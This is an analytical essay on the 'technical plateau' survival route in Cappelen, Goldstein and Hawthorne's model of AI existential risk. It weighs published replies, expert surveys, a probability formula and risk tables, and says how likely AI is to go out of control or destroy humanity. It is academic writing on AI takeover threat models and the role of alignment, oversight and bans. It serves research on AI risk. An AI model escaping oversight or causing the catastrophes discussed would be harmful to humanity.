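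The first two parts assume that human-level AI has been built and give reasons to think that progress will not stop at a safe level afterward. Only the third part concerns whether AI will get that far, and it is the most open to dispute. The scaling laws have held for some years but may fail before human level, and accuracy at predicting text is not the same as ability to do a job. Critics such as Gary Marcus argue that planning cannot come from scaling, and others expect developers to run out of human-written data. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such problems may matter for decades rather than millennia. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the claim about millennia depend mostly on the long horizon, with little support from the scaling laws.

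### What the published replies add

In her reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau would not end the danger. She compares the danger to a financial crisis, in which banks that depend on each other gradually lose resilience and a shock then brings many of them down, without any single powerful bank being the cause. Moderately capable AI, spread through government, business and the military, could weaken institutions in the same way even if the technology had stopped improving.

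Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne responded in December 2025 that their model can handle this case. They say that if relatively weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, that would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would have been powerful enough to cause extinction.

This keeps the definition consistent, but it makes a technical plateau much harder to reach. AI could stop improving tomorrow and the world might still not be on a technical plateau, since nobody knows how present systems would change institutions over a thousand years. Anyone who accepts the response should lower T, but forecasts of human-level AI can't be used to work out by how much.

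In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the method gives only an upper limit on the chance of destruction, because it leaves out any route to survival that nobody thought of. For example, many superhuman systems might hold each other in check, so that none could destroy humanity. People might then be as safe as they would be on a technical plateau. Adding a fifth route called "other" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not considered.

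The same objection applies to estimates that consider only one route. Someone who puts T at 10% after thinking only about language models has probably left out barriers that would show up later, so the 10% may be too low.

Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their estimate is an upper limit but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison gives their list too much credit, because people have long experience of friends missing parties but none of civilizations surviving powerful AI.

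Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, disputes the estimate of the moderate optimist, who gives every route a 50% chance for lack of better information. Some oversight methods use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they are useless once alignment has failed. If half of all oversight methods are of this kind, Grossi argues, oversight has a 25% chance of succeeding rather than 50%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Treating a ban as a crude form of oversight raises it to 10.4%. The obvious reply is that the original 50% already assumed that alignment and a ban had failed. The December response does not discuss his paper.

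Neither correction affects the technical plateau, which comes first and so doesn't depend on any other route. But Grossi himself notes that dividing probability equally among unknowns is controversial, and the technical plateau shows why. A person with no information might give it 50%, because it either happens or doesn't, or 25%, because it is one of four possibilities, along with a ban, a collapse and nothing stopping AI. That person would have no reason to prefer one way of listing the possibilities to the other.

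Grossi also shows how sensitive the total is to unknown routes. One extra route with a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's 6.25%, and four such routes cut it to 0.4%. He concludes that there is probably no sound basis for a single figure, or even a range, without an assumption about missed routes.

Two other replies concern different routes. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects to the second premise, not the first. He proposes a useful test that a "significant challenge" to a route should make the strong optimist's confidence in it unreasonable. The three challenges to a technical plateau probably pass, since they make a probability of 90% hard to defend, but they do much less to rule out 30%.

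Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that mass unemployment could unite labor movements behind a worldwide ban. They also point out that highly capable AI takes enormous investment, which will stop if investors no longer expect a profit. In that case progress could stop without a ban or a scientific barrier, and a survey respondent who answered "never" might have had this in mind.

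### From "never" to a technical plateau

The median expert on the LEAP panel left 20% for futures in which most panelists do not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Getting from there to a technical plateau takes several adjustments, and they do not all go the same way:

| Adjustment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove AI that arrives after 2100 but within a few thousand years | Down |
| Remove AGI that arrives while experts still dispute it | Down |
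| Add cases in which experts declare AGI too early | Up |
| Remove bans, collapse and loss of interest | Down |
| Restore cases in which a barrier existed but a ban or collapse came first | Slightly up |
| Remove AI that never reaches human level but is dangerous anyway | Down |
| Add AI that reaches human level but never becomes dangerous enough | Up |

The fifth adjustment is for overlap between the routes. Cappelen and colleagues consider the technical plateau first, so they count a world with an insurmountable scientific barrier as a plateau even if a war ends the research before anyone reaches the barrier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a barrier exists and an independent 20% chance that something else stops the research first. Removing every future that ended in some other way would reduce the plateau estimate from 10% to 8%.

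Some surveys have respondents assume that science continues uninterrupted, which rules out most non-technical reasons human-level AI might never be built. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average probability of "never" was between 3.8% and 18.4%, which excludes arrival as late as the year 5000. Davidson's probability that human-level AI is impossible, roughly 12% to 15% after accounting for the failures up to 2020, falls in the same range but began as a guess. At the low end, an expert on the LEAP panel could, without inconsistency, give a scientific barrier a probability of 1% or less.

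So let n be the chance that a scientific barrier would keep AI below human level even if nothing else stopped it. The expert figures allow anything from about 1% to the high teens. Two more quantities are needed to get from n to T:

- d is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity even though it never reaches human level.
- s is the chance that, if human-level AI is feasible, a barrier still stops AI before it has that power.

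The chance of a technical plateau is then

T = n × (1 − d) + (1 − n) × s

The stricter the definition of human-level AI, the higher d should be. Grace and colleagues require machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A system might never pass that test because it cannot cut hair, yet still be able to design a lethal virus. Cappelen and colleagues also interpret the technical plateau strongly, as ruling out any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity by going out of control or in the hands of terrorists. Their response to Vredenburgh raises d further.

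The arguments from self-improvement and from sheer numbers both support a low s, but the numbers argument is weaker than it looks, because millions of human-level systems have a great advantage over people only if they are cheap to run and someone gives them control of important things. If each cost as much as a skilled worker, there might never be enough of them to matter. Some experts evidently expect AI to stop short of superintelligence. A quarter of the AAAI Fellows in Etzioni's poll said it would never come, though they did not say whether AI would stop at a safe level.

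Two invented forecasters from the discussion of the LEAP panel show how the quantities combine. Forecaster A gave 1% to the technical problem never being solved, and forecaster B gave it 12%. If d is 50% for both, their chances of a technical plateau are as follows:

| Chance that AI stalls between human level and dangerous power (s) | Forecaster A (n = 1%) | Forecaster B (n = 12%) |
|---|---|---|
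| 0% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 20.3% | 23.6% |

The two forecasters' estimates for human-level AI differ by a factor of twelve. Their estimates for the technical plateau differ by a factor of less than two when s is 5%, and are nearly equal when s is 20%. This is because s applies to all the futures in which human-level AI is feasible, and both forecasters put the large majority of futures in that group. For forecaster B, raising s by ten points adds 8.8 points to T, while raising d by ten points subtracts only 1.2.

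This makes it hard to estimate T from a survey. The surveys and tournaments asked about something close to n, but none asked about s, which matters more.

### How much the plateau changes the risk

The alignment fan gives the other three routes chances of 20%, 50% and 40%, so the chance that all three fail is 24%. Multiplying that by 1 − T gives the third column of the next table. The other columns show the same calculation for three more of the imaginary people.

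| Technical plateau | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.9% | 22.8% | 47.9% | 69.3% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 19.2% | 40.3% | 58.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 12% | 25.2% | 36.5% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Plateau needed for a 5% risk | 60% | 79% | 90% | 93% |

Raising the chance of a technical plateau from 5% to 20% lowers the alignment fan's estimate of the chance of destruction by only 3.6 percentage points. Lowering that estimate to 5% would require a 79% chance of a plateau, far above any expert figure.

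On the alignment fan's estimates, adding ten points to the chance of a technical plateau also lowers the chance of destruction less than adding ten points to any other route. Raising T from 10% to 20% lowers it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 points for a ten-point increase on a ban, 3.6 on oversight and 4.3 on alignment. The increase helps most on the route that is already most likely to succeed, because it removes a larger share of that route's remaining chance of failure.

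Cappelen and colleagues make a similar calculation for both plateaus together. Someone who gives the plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the chance of destruction below 5%. If the plateaus have a combined 20% chance, alignment or oversight needs about 94%. Forecasters who consider both a plateau and destruction unlikely are relying almost entirely on alignment, oversight or some route not on the list.

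All these calculations hold the other three chances fixed while T changes, and that may be wrong. If AI is so difficult that it arrives only in 2800, people will have had centuries to work on controlling it. Someone who raises T because the science looks hard should perhaps raise A and O too. Links between the chances can also increase the danger. Grossi describes an attempted ban that cuts research funding but fails to stop AI, so that when a powerful system finally emerges, the methods for controlling it are outdated.

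### A claimed proof of impossibility

Opinion is not the only possible evidence for a technical plateau. A sound proof that human-level AI is impossible would outweigh any survey, and Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) claimed something close to one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their argument has three steps:

1. Treat the making of human-like AI as a learning problem. The engineer receives examples of situations paired with the ways people behave in them, and must find a program of limited size that matches human behavior noticeably better than chance.
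2. Show that any method that always solved this problem efficiently could also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.
3. Conclude that the learning problem is intractable, meaning that the work it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap between the claim and the proof. The claim is about the pattern of situations and behavior that an AI system would have to learn, but the proof allows any pattern, as long as a computer can efficiently generate examples of it.

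The gap matters because a problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about. Computer scientists know no efficient method that solves every timetabling problem, yet schools produce timetables every year. Human behavior is one highly structured pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard cases. Repairing the proof would require describing human behavior precisely enough to show that its structure doesn't make the problem easier, which is an enormous task.

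The critique agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is "inevitable", and it does not claim that human-level AI is possible.

Even a sound version of the proof would not establish a permanent technical plateau. It would rule out only learning from examples of behavior, and engineers might combine learning with other methods. It also concerns only machines that behave like people, but a machine could do people's work, or threaten them, without behaving like them. In the earlier formula, the proof would raise n, but d would still have to be estimated.

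### What AI could already do in 2026

If a technical barrier will keep AI below human level, it must lie beyond what AI can already do, so each new ability leaves fewer places where the barrier could be. By May 2026, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one system had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take skilled people about three hours.

These results count against several barriers that people might once have proposed, such as an inability to find long mathematical proofs or carry out a plan with many steps. But mathematics and programming are unusually favorable to AI because a computer can often check the answer. The results are weaker evidence against a barrier in manual work, or in work whose quality shows only after months.

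By October 2026 researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, and 22.3% of those in the Cybernews poll said it had. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a system could meet that poll's loose definition but not the LEAP panel's much stricter one.

If the 22.3% are right, n is zero under the poll's definition, and human-level AI in the looser sense can exist without an immediate catastrophe. A technical plateau would still be possible, and the remaining uncertainty would be about s, the chance that AI stalls before it becomes far more dangerous. A short period without catastrophe is very little evidence about s over thousands of years.

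### Why a slowdown would not settle the matter

If progress slows sharply by 2030, the cause could be a shortage of chips, electricity, data or money, none of which is permanent. AI research recovered from slumps in the 1970s and around 1990. Even a fifty-year standstill would take up less than 2% of a 3,000-year horizon.

A slowdown would still be some evidence. Take a forecaster who starts with a 10% chance that a permanent barrier exists below human level. If it exists, suppose there is a 60% chance that progress visibly slows by 2030, since the barrier might lie further off. If it doesn't, ordinary shortages still give a 30% chance of a slowdown. After seeing one, the forecaster should move to

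(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 18%

If there is no slowdown, the same figures lower the 10% to about 6%. Even if a barrier were certain to cause a slowdown by 2030, a slowdown would raise the 10% only to 27%, because ordinary shortages would remain a common explanation for it.

Yann LeCun's view that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence has a similarly limited effect, because it rules out only one method. Someone who is 90% sure that LeCun is right, and who sees a 5% chance that no other method will work within several thousand years, should put n at 4.5%. Becoming completely sure about language models would raise that to 5%. The chance that every other method fails matters more, and LeCun presumably considers it low, since he is looking for another method himself.

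Better evidence for a permanent barrier would be a general principle that explained why every method fails. Engineers dismiss perpetual motion machines because they would break a law of physics that has a huge amount of independent support, rather than because so many inventors have failed to build one. Nobody has found a comparable law against human-level AI, and any candidate would face the obvious difficulty of ruling out such AI while allowing for human brains. The next best evidence would be a long series of failures by well-funded teams using very different methods, but that would take generations to collect.

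### How much weight expert opinion deserves

There is a fair case for listening to AI researchers about whether human-level AI is impossible, which is partly a question of principle. They know in detail where current methods fail, and if there were a convincing argument for impossibility, many of them would probably have heard of it, and it would affect their answers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 84% of respondents named a year by which they gave HLMI a 90% chance of existing, which suggests that no such argument had persuaded them, although skeptics were under-represented.

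The case against relying on AI researchers' estimates is that researchers are experts in present methods, while the question covers every method anyone might try in several thousand years. No one has seen how forecasts that long turn out. People who think the goal is impossible may never enter the field, or may refuse to take the survey, as Hubert Dreyfus did. Complexity theorists, neuroscientists and philosophers also have relevant knowledge, but AI surveys mostly leave them out.

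Cappelen and colleagues write that their overall estimates of catastrophic risk fit well with surveys of the field, citing Grace and colleagues. This agreement only weakly supports either the estimates or the surveys, because Cappelen and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration, and other inputs in the same paper give anything from 0.01% to 81%. Their more modest description of their contribution, as a way to break such estimates into stages, is fair. Because each total combines several stages, agreement between totals does not confirm the figure for any single stage, including T.

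Expert opinion is probably too rough to distinguish a 2% chance of a technical plateau from a 20% chance. It is better evidence against a chance as high as 79%, the level at which the alignment fan's risk falls to 5%. Someone who accepts forecaster B's 12% for n and 50% for d would have to put s at about 83% to reach 79%. They would then believe that human-level AI is probably feasible and that scientific limits will almost certainly stop it from becoming much more dangerous. Surveys about whether human-level AI will ever be built don't support the second belief, and the arguments from self-improvement and numbers count against it.
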